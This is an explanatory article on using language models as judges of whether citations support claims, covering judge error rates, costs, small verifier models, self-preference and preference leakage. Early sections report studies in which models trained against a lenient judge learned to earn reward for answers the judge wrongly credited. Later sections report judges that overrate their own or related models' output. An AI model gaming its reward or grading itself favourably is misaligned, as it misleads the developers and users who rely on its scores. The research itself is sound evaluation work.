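The difference matters most when developers train a model on the judge's verdicts. In reinforcement learning, the model writes many answers, the judge scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. With Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge, nearly half of the good citations would get no reward, so the model might learn to cite less or to copy its sources' wording. With GPT-5.4-mini, one bad citation in seven would get full reward, so the model might learn to produce more bad citations of the kind this judge accepts. These are predictions, because Leung and colleagues did not train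 a model.

A judge can be lenient without doing harm. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) points out that a fixed bias shifts all of a judge's scores by the same amount, so it cannot make true quality fall while the scores rise. The danger comes from judging errors that the model being trained can learn to trigger.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a small model to meet checklists of criteria in medicine and science, with either GPT-4o-mini or GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. They had three leading models regrade its answers. Under GPT-4o-mini, the judge's scores kept rising while the regraded scores levelled off. In medicine, the share of newly credited criteria that all three models rejected grew from 39% to 65%. Under GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 21%. The most common error was accepting an answer that met only one part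 of a two-part criterion, much like marking a partly supported claim as fully supported.

This experiment shows that a judge can be too weak, but its stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B, was far from the most capable model available. GPT-OSS-120B was also the cheapest judge in Leung and colleagues' study, where it agreed with the majority of the three leading models on 92.1% of the medical criteria, against 92.6% for GPT-5 and 82.9% for GPT-4o-mini. When Mahmoud and colleagues trained models two and four times as large with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the rejected share started near 39% and again rose by about 25 points. The judge's accuracy therefore mattered more than the size of the model it was grading, at least over that range.

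### The limits of a single report

Only 18.4% of the pairs in Leung and colleagues' report have factual support, a deliberately low share that affects the comparison between judges. Claude Opus 4.6 graded about 8% of the pairs wrongly and GPT-5.4-mini about 15%. If 80% had factual support and each judge's false-fail and false-pass rates stayed the same, Claude Opus 4.6 would be wrong on about 26% and GPT-5.4-mini on about 17%, because false fails would then affect the overall error rate more than false passes.

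Drift also depends on the share of good citations. GPT-5.4-mini's pass rate is 8 points too high in this report, but with 80% good citations it would be about 12 points too low. Drift measured on one set of answers therefore doesn't predict drift on another. Even whether a judge is strict or lenient can change. GPT-OSS-120B is among the strictest judges of support here, but it was lenient in the 2025 TREC contest.

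Two of the judges, GPT-5-mini and Claude Opus 4.6, also helped produce the labels, and each leads one of the two tables. The six labelling models agreed on 82% of the support decisions and 58% of the relevance decisions, and a person confirmed those grades. On these pairs, the two judges could lose points only by giving a different grade from the one they gave when labelling.

Leung and colleagues answer that the 378 contested decisions offer a comparison independent of the labelling models. GPT-5-mini still leads on relevance in these decisions, with an F1 of 0.832. On support, Claude Opus 4.6 falls to 0.672 and GPT-5.4-mini rises to 0.780, the highest score. Only the three judges with positive drift improved on the contested support decisions, perhaps because more of those citations were good. But the main finding does not depend on the two labelling judges. Without them, Claude Sonnet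 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite lead on support with nearly equal scores, though their prices differ 17-fold.

The judges may not be equally good even though their intervals overlap, because a study with only 115 supported pairs could miss a real difference of several points. A direct test on the same pairs would be more sensitive than comparing eight separate intervals. The judges certainly differ in how they err, since false fail rates of 18% and 47% are too far apart to be due to chance.

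The planted errors may also be easier to spot than natural ones. On average, the judges rejected about 86% of the subtlest edits and nearly all of the claims the researchers had negated. By contrast, Verma's judges missed about half of the citations to a wrong page in the right court opinion. The report is a fair test of whether judges catch altered facts, but a weaker test of whether they accept a source that covers a claim's topic without supporting the claim.

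### Small models trained to check support

A developer can also use a model trained only to check whether a source supports a claim. The largest model in *MiniCheck* has 770 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), while leading models have many billions. It matched GPT-4's accuracy on this task at about 1/400 of the cost.

Its training data target the difficulty in the airline example. For each fact in a claim, GPT-4 wrote two sentences that support the fact only when read together, then combined the sentences into a document. Leaving out one sentence of a pair produced a similar document that no longer supports the claim. The small model learned from 14,000 synthetic examples, including these, and 21,000 existing ones. The developer therefore pays for a strong model once, to create training data, instead of each time a citation is graded.

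*MiniCheck* also introduced LLM-AggreFact, a public benchmark that now combines eleven sets of human-labeled claims. The benchmark's *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality* reports that checking the whole benchmark could cost $100 with GPT-4 and $1 with a small model. A 7-billion-parameter version of MiniCheck led the leaderboard at that time.

A small judge model works well only with the right training. In *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025), the general-purpose Llama 3.1 8B averages 61 out of 100 across the benchmark's datasets, while Llama 3.1 405B averages 83 and MiniCheck averages 86. *ThinknCheck* (2026) describes a one-billion-parameter model trained to write out its reasoning before its verdict.

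By November 2026, "decision models", which return a choice and a probability instead of text, held the leaderboard's top five places. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) lists systems with 27 billion parameters at 78.7% to 79.5% balanced accuracy and one with 9 billion at 77.8%. The researchers sell a checker that combines several models and scored 79.5%. They also tested an unnamed general-purpose frontier model alone on a sample of 2,992 claims. It scored 79.6%, compared with 78.7% and 77.8% for two decision models.

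*Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (Do Rosario and Atef, 2026) compared the decision model Jev with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 495 claims from the benchmark. Jev cost about 5 cents per thousand claims, and GPT-6 Astra cost $8.93, 187 times as much. Jev's balanced accuracy was 73.3% and GPT-6 Astra's was 73.8%. The interval for the difference runs from 5.6 points in GPT-6 Astra's favour to 4.5 in Jev's, so the result does not prove that either model is more accurate or that they are equal.

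In both tests, the specialised models made different errors from the frontier model:

| Judge | Claims | False pass rate | False fail rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 495 | 23% | 18% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 495 | 14% | 27% |
| First decision model in *GauntletScore* | 2,992 | 32% | 11% |
| Second decision model in *GauntletScore* | 2,992 | 33% | 11% |
| Unnamed frontier model | 2,992 | 21% | 20% |

The frontier models accepted fewer bad citations but also rejected more good ones. If 100 of 1,000 citations were bad, these rates imply that GPT-6 Astra would catch about nine more bad citations than Jev and wrongly flag about 76 more good ones. A law firm might accept the extra false flags to catch more bad citations, while a team that checks every flag by hand might not.

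Some of this difference may come from each model's threshold for passing a citation. Goo and colleagues found that a verifier with 3 billion parameters separated good citations from bad as well as GPT-4o did, even though their error rates were very different. Jev returned probabilities, so a developer could adjust its threshold, whereas GPT-6 Astra returned only a verdict.

Do Rosario and Atef also simulated a system that accepts Jev's confident verdicts and sends the rest to GPT-6 Astra. It reached 74.1% balanced accuracy at $2.92 per thousand claims, about a third of the cost of using GPT-6 Astra for every claim. Sending the same share of claims at random worked equally well, so Jev's confidence did not clearly help identify the claims that needed the stronger model. The combined system still accepted 19% of the bad claims.

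### Where a stronger judge helps

The stronger judge may be worth its price when sources are long. One set in LLM-AggreFact pairs news articles with summaries several sentences long. Hobbs and Hinson's frontier model scored 75% on a sample of it, while the six leading systems on the leaderboard scored 64% to 68% on the full set. In Do Rosario and Atef's test, GPT-6 Astra scored 69% on this set and Jev 49%. The evidence is thin, since the full set has only 57 unsupported claims and Do Rosario and Atef's sample has seven. GPT-6 Astra did much worse than Jev on another set, which contains answers to experts' questions.

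Splitting the summaries into sentences may recover part of this advantage without a stronger model. In the news set, Hobbs and Hinson's checker correctly judged 15 claims that one of its decision models got wrong. Eight of those gains came from reading the summary one sentence at a time.

More capable judges were also better at catching wrong pages in legal citations, though not consistently. In Verma's tests on court opinions, GPT-5 caught 56% of them and GPT-4.1 caught 38%, with nearly equal rates of false alarms. But Gemini 2.5 Flash did slightly better than the newer and larger Gemini 3.1 Pro.

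Letting a model reason before answering had a clearer effect. With a high reasoning setting, GPT-5.4 caught 60% of the wrong pages in opinions, up from 49%, and 82% of those in briefs, up from 64%. It also rejected slightly fewer valid citations. GPT-6 Astra gained almost nothing from a higher setting in Do Rosario and Atef's test, but their prompt told it to give no reasoning in its reply, and it reasoned very little internally.

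A cheap judge can also fail badly on legal work. In *Designing Efficient Verifiers for Legal Agents*, Trivedy, Broekhuizen and colleagues (2026) had several judges apply 2,348 criteria to an agent's legal work and compared their verdicts with those of Claude Opus 4.7. Claude Haiku 4.5 passed 48% of the criteria that Claude Opus 4.7 failed, though it had accepted only about 11% of the bad citations in Leung and colleagues' report. DeepSeek V4 Flash, an open model that can cost about a thousandth as much as Claude Opus 4.7, passed 11%. Telling it to check each part of a criterion separately lowered this to 9.5%. These figures measure how closely the judges matched Claude Opus 4.7, not how accurate they were, because no person labelled the criteria.

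Checking a mathematical proof takes more reasoning than checking most citations, but the accuracy gap between smaller and frontier models is modest there too. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) compared four open models with two frontier ones on proofs that people had graded. The smaller models were at most about 10% less accurate, but up to 25% less consistent when they graded the same proof again. With better prompts, the open Qwen3.5-35B performed as well as Gemini 3.1 Pro.

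### Which form of the rule holds

The judge does not have to be the stronger model overall to check a short claim against a passage it has been given. Several cheap judges performed nearly as well as expensive ones, and small trained models led a benchmark built for this task. Overall capability is still a reasonable guide when the source is long, when a claim has several parts, or when there are no labels to show how well a judge performs, as labels did for Claude Haiku 4.5 on the legal criteria.

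The task sense holds, and it can favour the cheaper model. At the error rates on the 495 claims, GPT-6 Astra would make fewer errors than the answering model only if less than about 76% of that model's citations were good. For Jev, the threshold is about 81%. Above its threshold, each judge is subject to Dorner and colleagues' limit and could save at most half of the human labels. The benchmark's claims may be harder than ordinary citations, so the real thresholds could be higher.

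A developer should compare judges on labelled pairs of claims and sources from the system they will grade, including long sources and claims with several parts. The developer should set separate limits on how often a judge may wrongly pass a citation and how often it may wrongly fail one. The cheapest judge within both limits is good enough. If that judge's verdicts also train the answering model, the developer should repeat the test during training, because the model may learn to make the errors that the judge misses.

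## Why a model should not grade its own citations

The rule of separation excludes the answering model as a judge, even if it is the cheapest one within a developer's error limits. The model may show self-preference, a bias towards its own text, and it may repeat the misreading that produced a bad citation.

Suppose an answering model reads the wrong row of a table and gives Germany the unemployment rate of a neighbouring country. When the same model checks the claim, it may read the wrong row again and pass the citation. A model that repeats this mistake would pass the claim even if another model had written it, whereas a judge with self-preference would pass the claim in its own wording but might reject it in another model's.

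Self-preference and misreading both raise the judge's false pass rate on its own citations, but they need different remedies. Rewording the claims before grading might reduce self-preference, but it would not stop the judge from misreading the table. A different judge helps with misreading only if it misreads different passages, and separate models also share errors.

### Recognition and familiarity

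Early research offered two explanations for self-preference. One was that models recognize their own writing. In 2024, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng found that models' preference for their own news summaries correlated with their ability to tell those summaries from others.

Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, suggest that models may favor their own writing because its wording is familiar. They measured familiarity with perplexity, which is how poorly a model predicts the words of a text. The judge models graded low-perplexity text higher than human raters did, whether or not the judges had written it.

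A model writes by choosing words it considers likely, so its own text tends to look likely to it when it acts as the judge. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (Koyama, Wada et al., 2026) gives this as a reason to expect self-preference. If familiarity is the whole cause, a judge should also favour another model's text that reads like its own, whereas if the cause is that the judge recognises its own writing, it should favour only text it takes to be its own.

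### Twelve judges and yes-or-no verdicts

Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, had 12 models grade their own output and one another's. The judge sees one output and one criterion, and answers yes or no. This is close to the format of a citation check, although the criteria concern other things:

- **Instruction following.** The 541 prompts contain instructions that a program can check, such as a ban on commas.
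- **Code.** The judge decides whether a program passes a given test. There are 177 problems with 5,685 tests, and running the code gives the true answer.
- **Medical answers.** People wrote the criteria for 5,000 conversations, and many of them are subjective. There is no answer key, so a majority vote of five judges takes its place.

For each judge, the researchers calculate a ratio:

self-preference ratio = false pass rate on the judge's own output / average false pass rate on unrelated models' output

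A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. "Unrelated" leaves out models from the judge's own family, which it may also favour. The table gives the ratios for six of the judges, with 95% confidence intervals, and counts for all twelve:

| Judge | Instruction following | Code | Medical answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.47 (0.48–2.53) | 20.15 (16.57–24.58) | 1.54 (1.44–1.64) |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 1.30 (0.81–1.85) | 5.97 (4.91–7.18) | 1.00 (0.94–1.06) |
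| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 (0.64–1.32) | 1.78 (1.58–1.99) | 0.93 (0.86–1.01) |
| Qwen3 235B | 1.30 (1.11–1.48) | 0.83 (0.62–1.07) | 1.12 (1.07–1.18) |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.08 (1.02–1.14) | 1.03 (0.97–1.08) | 1.10 (1.08–1.12) |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.12 (0.98–1.27) | 1.34 (1.30–1.38) | 0.71 (0.69–0.73) |
| Clearly above 1, of 12 | 2 | 8 | 6 |
| Clearly below 1, of 12 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

The same judge can favour its own output on one task and not on another. Llama 4 Maverick graded its own code too leniently, but graded its own medical answers more strictly than other models' answers. In instruction following, GPT-5 wrongly passed seven of the 32 instructions that its own output broke. Its interval for this task is wide because there were only 32 such cases.

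The medical ratios are probably too low for some judges, because the vote that replaces the answer key includes a model from each judge's family. When Pombal and colleagues left the judge's family out of the vote, GPT-5's ratio rose from 1.54 to 1.67 and GPT-OSS-120B's from 1.00 to 1.26.

Results have been more uniform when judges rank or score outputs. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight models ranked one another's medical answers along with their own. Every model favoured its own answers, ranking them an average of 1.22 places higher than the other models did. All twelve judges in Koyama and colleagues' study favoured their own image captions, but the researchers standardised the scores, so the results don't show how large the preference was in points. Pombal and colleagues found much stronger self-preference when a judge chose between two outputs than when it graded one at a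 time, so a yes-or-no citation check uses one of the safer formats.

Pombal and colleagues then tested the proposed causes. They asked nine open models whether each output was their own. On code, the ratio was 1.88 for outputs that a judge recognised as its own and 0.72 for those it did not. The gap was smaller on medical answers (1.01 and 0.78) and on instruction following (1.16 and 1.09). These results fit the recognition theory, but recognised outputs may differ in other ways.

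Familiarity explained less, since the ratio on code was still 1.48 among the quarter of outputs with the lowest perplexity, where a judge's own text and other models' text are about equally familiar. Length also mattered, with a ratio on code of 0.90 for the shortest quarter of a judge's outputs and 5.32 for the longest. Self-preference may be weaker in citation checks because the claims are usually one sentence long, which leaves little style to recognise.

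### From a ratio to points

A high ratio between a judge's false pass rate for its own citations and its rate for other models' does not always mean a large effect on the score. Suppose a model produces 1,000 citations, 200 of them unsupported, and then judges them itself. If it wrongly passes 6% of its own unsupported citations and 4% of other models', the ratio is 1.5. It passes 12 of its 200 unsupported citations instead of eight, which raises its reported pass rate by 0.4 percentage points.

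| False pass rate, own and others' | Ratio | Bad citations in 1,000 | Extra false passes | Rise in pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6% and 4% | 1.5 | 200 | 4 | 0.4 points |
| 60% and 40% | 1.5 | 200 | 40 | 4 points |
| 38% and 1.9% | 20 | 200 | 72 | 7.2 points |
| 38% and 1.9% | 20 | 20 | 7 | 0.7 points |

The last two rows use GPT-5's false pass rates on code. GPT-5 wrongly passed 128 of the 337 tests its own programs failed, or 38%, compared with an average of 1.9% of unrelated models' failures. Because GPT-5's code passed about 94% of roughly 5,800 tests, the extra false passes add only about two points to its score.

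The ratio of the two rates is more informative for a tool that removes bad citations. A rate of 6% instead of 4% would let 50% more bad citations reach the reader, even though the score hardly changes.

The ratio also leaves out false fails. A judge can favour its own model by rejecting fewer of its good citations. If b is the share of citations that are supported, the full effect on the pass rate is:

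rise in pass rate = (1 − b) × (own false pass rate − others') + b × (others' false fail rate − own)

If 800 of 1,000 citations are good and the judge's false fail rate is one percentage point lower for its own citations, their pass rate rises by 0.8 points, twice the effect of the false passes in the example.

When GPT-5 judged medical answers, it favored its own by about 4.6 points out of 100, after Pombal and colleagues adjusted for its general strictness. It wrongly passed 8.3% of the criteria that its own answers failed, compared with 5.4% for other models' answers. Its answers failed about a quarter of the criteria, so this difference accounts for less than one of the 4.6 points. The rest probably comes from GPT-5 wrongly failing its own answers less often on criteria they met, although the score also gives some criteria more weight than others.

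*Composition, Not Conversation* (2026) measures self-preference in points. Eleven models that read both images and text graded their own and one another's conversations. The score a model gives itself depends partly on how good its conversations are and partly on how lenient it is as a judge. To remove both influences, the researchers subtract the average score the model receives from all judges and the average score it gives all models, then add back the overall average.

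For example, a model might give itself 80 and give all models an average of 70. If the average score it receives from all judges is 74 and the overall average is 68, its bonus to itself is 80 − 74 − 70 + 68, or 4 points.

The bonus averaged 2.6 points and ranged from 0.5 to 12.9, and the weakest model in the study had the largest. The judges' average scores across all models differed far more, from 40 to 72 out of 100. The choice of judge can therefore affect a single system's score much more than whether the judge grades itself. Goo and colleagues found between 3% and 18% unsupported citations with five different verifiers, which suggests the same is true for citations.

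If a judge gives its own answers a bonus of even a few points, it can decide a ranking, because the bonus helps only one of the models. In *K-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of scientific requests to AI agents, two of the three judges were also being ranked. One of them, GPT-5.6 Sol, was the strictest judge but gave itself a bonus about twice as large as the gap between first and second place. The benchmark hid the models' names from the judges, but the judges could still see each model's writing style.

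### Favouritism or difficulty

A judge model may prefer its own answers because they are better. *Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues, 2025) therefore used human ratings as a reference, and found that Claude 1.3 and GPT-4 still overrated their own answers. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) measures how much more a judge favours its own or a related model than people do, then subtracts how much more six control judges favour that model than people do. The result was positive for most pairs of judge and model.

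Human ratings show whether an answer is good, but not how hard it is to judge. A model's wrong answers tend to be on questions it finds difficult. It may be close to guessing when it judges those answers. If so, it would accept many wrong answers regardless of their source.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this with 16 models on nine datasets. The test has three steps:

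1. The judge chooses between its own answer and one from a reference model. The researchers keep the cases in which the judge's answer is the worse one and record the probability that it votes for itself.
2. They replace the judge's answer with one from a third model that is also worse than the reference answer, and the judge votes again.
3. They subtract the second probability from the first. Only the difference counts as self-preference.

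On average, 89.6% of the self-preference that earlier methods would have reported disappeared. About half of the results lost statistical significance, and 44% showed no self-preference or a preference against the judge's own answer.

On questions about a written passage, Llama 3.1 8B voted for its own wrong answer with an average probability of 33.5%, compared with 41.1% for another model's wrong answer. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 also showed no self-preference on the news summaries that Panickssery, Bowman and Feng used. Some larger models still favoured their own answers. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, Llama 3.3 70B was 23 percentage points more likely to vote for its own wrong answer than for another model's, although this result is based on 58 questions.

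Repeated mistakes could account for some of the remaining difference. A judge that repeats its mistake when grading will vote for its own wrong answer but may reject a different wrong answer. Roytburg and colleagues therefore reran the test using only third-model answers that contained the same mistake as the judge's answer. The results were consistent with the main ones but less precise, which suggests that repeated mistakes do not explain most of the remaining difference.

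These findings conflict with those of Pombal and colleagues less than the 89.6% figure suggests, because earlier methods counted every vote for a judge's own worse answer as self-preference, whereas Pombal and colleagues already divide by the false pass rate on other models' output. If about a tenth of the probability remains after the control, a judge is about 1.12 times as likely to vote for its own worse answer as for another model's. That is close to the average of the twelve ratios for instruction following, which is 1.13.

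GPT-5's ratio of 20 on code is harder to reconcile. To check whether difficulty could explain it, Pombal and colleagues grouped the programs by how accurately all 12 judges had graded them. GPT-5's ratio was about 14 among the harder programs and 7 in an easier group. In the easiest group, GPT-5 wrongly passed none of its own failing programs.

A comparison closer to Roytburg and colleagues' control uses only tests that both GPT-5 and one other model failed. On those tests, GPT-5's ratio was 5.5 compared with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 12.3 compared with Qwen3 235B. On medical answers, both ratios were about 1.45. Difficulty therefore explains only part of GPT-5's self-preference.

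The remaining effect on code may come from GPT-5 misreading its programs the same way twice. Its failed programs contain bugs it missed while writing them, so it may miss them again when grading. Another model can fail the same test because of a different bug, which GPT-5 detects. This is a good reason not to let GPT-5 grade its own code, but weaker evidence that it favours text because it wrote it.

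The studies also differ in their models and the form of their verdicts. Roytburg and colleagues had judges choose between two answers and mostly used older models, such as Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and GPT-4o. Pombal and colleagues used newer models and asked for yes-or-no verdicts. Neither study tested citations.

Neither study found that reasoning reliably helps. When Roytburg and colleagues asked judges to reason step by step, self-preference fell for some models and rose for others, including several Qwen models. When judging instruction following, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was right 84% of the time by default and 92% with a low reasoning setting, but its self-preference ratio rose from 0.98 to 1.56. The ratio may have risen only because its false passes fell faster on other models' output than on its own.

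### The nearest tests to citation support

No one appears to have published a test of self-preference on claim-citation pairs. Two benchmarks come close, because their judges check whole answers against a source document.

In *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard*, Jacovi, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave models a document and a request, such as to summarize it or answer a question. They counted an answer as accurate only if the document supported every claim that needed support. They report that models rated their own answers 3.23% higher on average, but do not explain how they calculated this figure.

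Their published scores allow a separate estimate. The table gives the percentage of answers that each judge accepted, averaged over the benchmark's public and private halves:

| Answers from | Gemini 1.5 Pro as judge | GPT-4o as judge | Claude 3.5 Sonnet as judge | Own verdict minus the other judges' average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 90.0 | 74.6 | 83.6 | +10.9 |
| GPT-4o | 87.4 | 73.8 | 78.3 | −9.0 |
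| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.4 | 73.3 | 85.0 | +4.1 |

The figures in the last column are misleading on their own. GPT-4o seems to underrate itself only because it grades every model strictly, and Gemini seems to overrate itself because it grades leniently. Averaging the three figures cancels out these differences in strictness and leaves a bonus of 2.0 points. Each published score has a margin of error of two or three points, so this is weak evidence of a small effect.

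The judges' ordinary errors were much larger. When tested against human labels, each with its best prompt, the judges accepted 32% to 56% of the inaccurate answers.

*Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) found even less self-preference. Three judges looked for unsupported content in 511 answers from each of the same three models. Gemini 2.0 Flash found 31 faulty answers among its own, while the other judges found 52 and 71. But it was just as lenient towards OpenAI's o3-mini, finding 29 faulty answers, and it ranked itself second while both other judges ranked it first. None of the three judges ranked itself higher than the others ranked it.

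The same calculation as for the previous benchmark gives an average bonus of about two answers in 511, or 0.4 points. These judges also saw other models' answers to the same task, with errors marked by people, which may have reduced any bias.

*LLMs are Biased Evaluators But Not Biased for Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2024) offers indirect evidence that self-preference is weak when a model works from sources. Models that answered questions from a mix of passages, including some they had written, showed little preference for their own and tended to rely on the accurate ones. But the experiment did not test whether models favor claims they have written, which is the concern when a model grades its own citations.

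A developer can run the missing test on their own system. People label citations from the judge's own model and from an unrelated one, and the developer compares the judge's false pass rates on the unsupported ones. The number of labels needed depends on the size of the difference. For 95% confidence and an 80% chance of detecting it, the approximate numbers are:

| False pass rates to tell apart | Unsupported citations needed from each model |
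|---|---|
| 6% and 4% | 1,900 |
| 40% and 25% | 150 |
| 38% and 1.9% | 20 |

If only a fifth of the citations are bad, people must label about five times as many citations as the number of bad ones the test needs. A small test can therefore rule out a bias as large as GPT-5's on code, but not a bias of a few points.

The developer can also reword the judge's own unsupported claims, without changing their meaning, to distinguish self-preference from repeated misreading. If the false pass rate falls, the judge was probably responding to the wording. If the rate stays higher than it is for the other model's errors, repeated misreading is more likely.

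### Revising a draft and reporting a score

A model can check its own citations before the reader sees the answer and remove or replace those that fail. A false pass leaves a bad citation in place, so the answer is no worse than it would be without the check. The harm comes from false fails, which remove good citations or trigger unnecessary searches. But when the model grades its own citations for the reported score, each false pass makes the system look better than it is.

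Suppose a draft has 800 good citations and 200 bad ones. The answering model checks them, catches 60% of the bad ones and wrongly removes 5% of the good ones:

| | Good | Bad | Share good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft | 800 | 200 | 80% |
| After revision | 760 | 80 | 90.5% |

The revision improved the answer, although it removed 40 good citations. Every remaining citation has passed the model's own check, so if the model grades the revised answer and repeats its verdicts, the score will be 100%. A separate judge with a false fail rate of 5% and a false pass rate of 25% would give a score of about 88%, which is much closer to the truth. The model's score would be too high even without self-preference, because the only errors left after the revision are those the model cannot detect.

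*When Correct Edges Cannot Be Verified* (2026) describes a system that uses one model to add missing facts to a knowledge graph and a different model to grade them. A knowledge graph is a database of facts such as people's places of birth. The first model finds passages, takes a candidate fact from them and judges whether the passages support it. If they do not, it searches again, and after three failed attempts it leaves the fact out. For the reported scores, the second model grades the accepted facts with a stricter prompt.

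The researchers also applied the model's check to facts from an earlier system that generates them without evidence, and how much it helped varied by dataset. On one dataset, the check rejected 453 of 507 facts, and the share with strict support, according to the separate judge, rose from 2.3% to 11.1%. On another, it rejected 285 of 370, but the share stayed at about 3.5%.

The full system, which starts from retrieved passages, did better, with strict support for 16.8% and 11.7% of the facts it accepted. But the separate judge still rejected most of what the model had approved, so a score based on the model's own approvals would have been misleading. This gap is not a measure of self-preference, since the judge had stricter instructions and the system could accept a fact when the model was uncertain.

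The rule that a model should never grade its own citations is therefore too strong for checking drafts. It is a sound default for reported scores and for any ranking that includes the judge's own model, because the size of the judge's bias is unknown without human labels and can vary by task.

Comparing judges on labeled citations can sometimes show that the answering model is the best judge available. Suppose it passes 12% of its own bad citations and 8% of other models', while a separate judge passes 25% of the answering model's bad citations. If both judges fail good citations at the same rate, the answering model is the more accurate judge for this system, even though it favors its own citations. The labeled citations must come from the answering model, since the 8% rate on other models' citations would understate how often it passes its own bad ones.

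When the same model writes answers and grades their citations, replacing it changes both the answers and the judge. A higher score may then reflect better citations or a more lenient judge, and finding out which requires new labels. If the same separate judge grades the old and new answers, only the answers change.

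## Judges related to the graded model, and panels of judges

A separate judge model is not always independent of the answering model. It may be a smaller model from the same company, or one trained on the answering model's outputs. Even an unrelated judge may misread the same passages that the answering model misread.

### Models from the same family

Pombal and colleagues also calculated their self-preference ratio using the output of other models in each judge's family instead of the judge's own. A ratio of 1 again means no favouritism.

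| Judge | Code, own output | Code, relatives | Medical answers, own output | Medical answers, relatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.15 | 11.91 | 1.54 | 1.37 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 5.97 | 8.95 | 1.00 | 1.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.78 | 1.62 | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.34 | 1.20 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.83 | 1.18 | 1.12 | 1.06 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.03 | 1.04 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| Clearly above 1, of 12 | 8 | 11 | 6 | 7 |

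Outside OpenAI's models, judges mostly have similar ratios for their own output and their relatives' output, so having a related model judge instead may remove little of the bias. On instruction following, only three of the twelve judges clearly favoured their relatives, with ratios of 1.03 to 1.18.

GPT-OSS-120B's ratio for relatives on code is probably high partly because its only relative in the study is GPT-5, whose few bugs are likely to be hard for any judge to spot.

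A model family can also extend beyond one company, because many developers build on other companies' open models. Koyama and colleagues found that four image-captioning models built on Alibaba's Qwen tended to favour one another. LLaVA-1.5, another open model, favoured two successors that reuse parts of its training.

### Judges that taught the answering model

Developers often train a small model on text written by a stronger one. If the stronger model later judges the small model's answers, it may favour them because they share its style. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) named and measured this effect in *Preference Leakage*.

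In one study, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered 30,000 prompts, and the researchers trained a separate copy of a small model, Mistral 7B, on each set of answers. These three student models then answered questions from two public benchmarks, and the three original models judged which of two students had answered better.

The preference leakage score compares a student model's win rate when its own teacher judges with its average win rate across both teachers as judges. Suppose GPT-4o's student beats Gemini's student 60% of the time when GPT-4o judges and 40% when Gemini judges. Its average win rate is 50%, and its win rate under GPT-4o is 20% higher than that average. If there are no ties, Gemini's student also wins 60% of the time when Gemini judges and 50% on average, so the score for the pair is 20%.

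The score was 23.6% for GPT-4o and Gemini, 16.4% for Llama and Gemini, and about zero for GPT-4o and Llama. GPT-4o and Llama may still have been biased as judges, because the measure cannot detect a preference that both teachers share.

For GPT-4o and Gemini, the researchers then varied how closely the judge was related to the model that wrote the training data:

| Judge | Score |
|---|---|
| The model that wrote the training data | 23.6% |
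| A model that taught the writer of the training data | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| A close relative of the writer (GPT-4 Turbo for GPT-4o) | 8.9% |
| An older relative (GPT-3.5 Turbo for GPT-4o) | 2.8% |

The bias was almost as large after a second round of training. It was much smaller when the judge was only a relative of the teacher, although the older judges were also less capable, which may have affected their verdicts. The training method also made a difference, and the score was 5.2% when the students learned from the teacher's choices between pairs of answers instead of from its text.

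Style accounts for some of the effect. In a follow-up, the score for GPT and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0% after another model rewrote the answers to remove stylistic habits without changing their meaning. The judges did no better than guessing when asked to identify their students' answers, so asking a judge whether it recognises a text will not expose this bias.

Li and colleagues did not test citations, but citation checks are probably less vulnerable, since the effect was smallest on questions with a definite answer, such as mathematics.

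Company names do not always show whether two models are related through training. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) reports that Perplexity built its decision model, Decider, on Alibaba's Qwen3.8, and that Decider's training code uses an OpenAI model to label some of the data. Decider is therefore not a fully independent judge of answers from Qwen or OpenAI models. Most companies do not publish these details about how their models were trained.

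The answering system may also use the judge model as a component, for example to choose passages or filter citations. *When the LLM Judge Is Also a System Component* compares grading such a system with the same judge to defining relevant documents as the top 20 results from BM25, a keyword search method, and then finding that BM25 gets a perfect score. Filtering with a judge can improve answers by human standards, but a score from the same judge also rewards the system for agreeing with the judge.

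### Unrelated models that make the same mistakes

In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), Goel, Strüber and colleagues tested whether judges favour models that make mistakes similar to their own, whoever built them. Raw agreement is a poor measure of similarity because two accurate models often agree by both being right. Their measure, chance adjusted probabilistic agreement (CAPA), uses the formula for Cohen's kappa but defines observed and chance agreement differently.

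Observed agreement is the probability that the two models pick the same option, given the probabilities each assigns to the options. Chance agreement is what two independent models of the same accuracy would reach if they spread their mistakes evenly over the wrong options. With four options and accuracies a and b, it is:

chance agreement = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b) / 3

Suppose two models give the same answer to 75% of the questions. If each is right 60% of the time, chance agreement is 41.3% and CAPA is (0.75 − 0.413) / (1 − 0.413), or 0.57. If each is right 80% of the time, chance agreement is 65% and CAPA is only 0.28, because accuracy alone explains most of the agreement.

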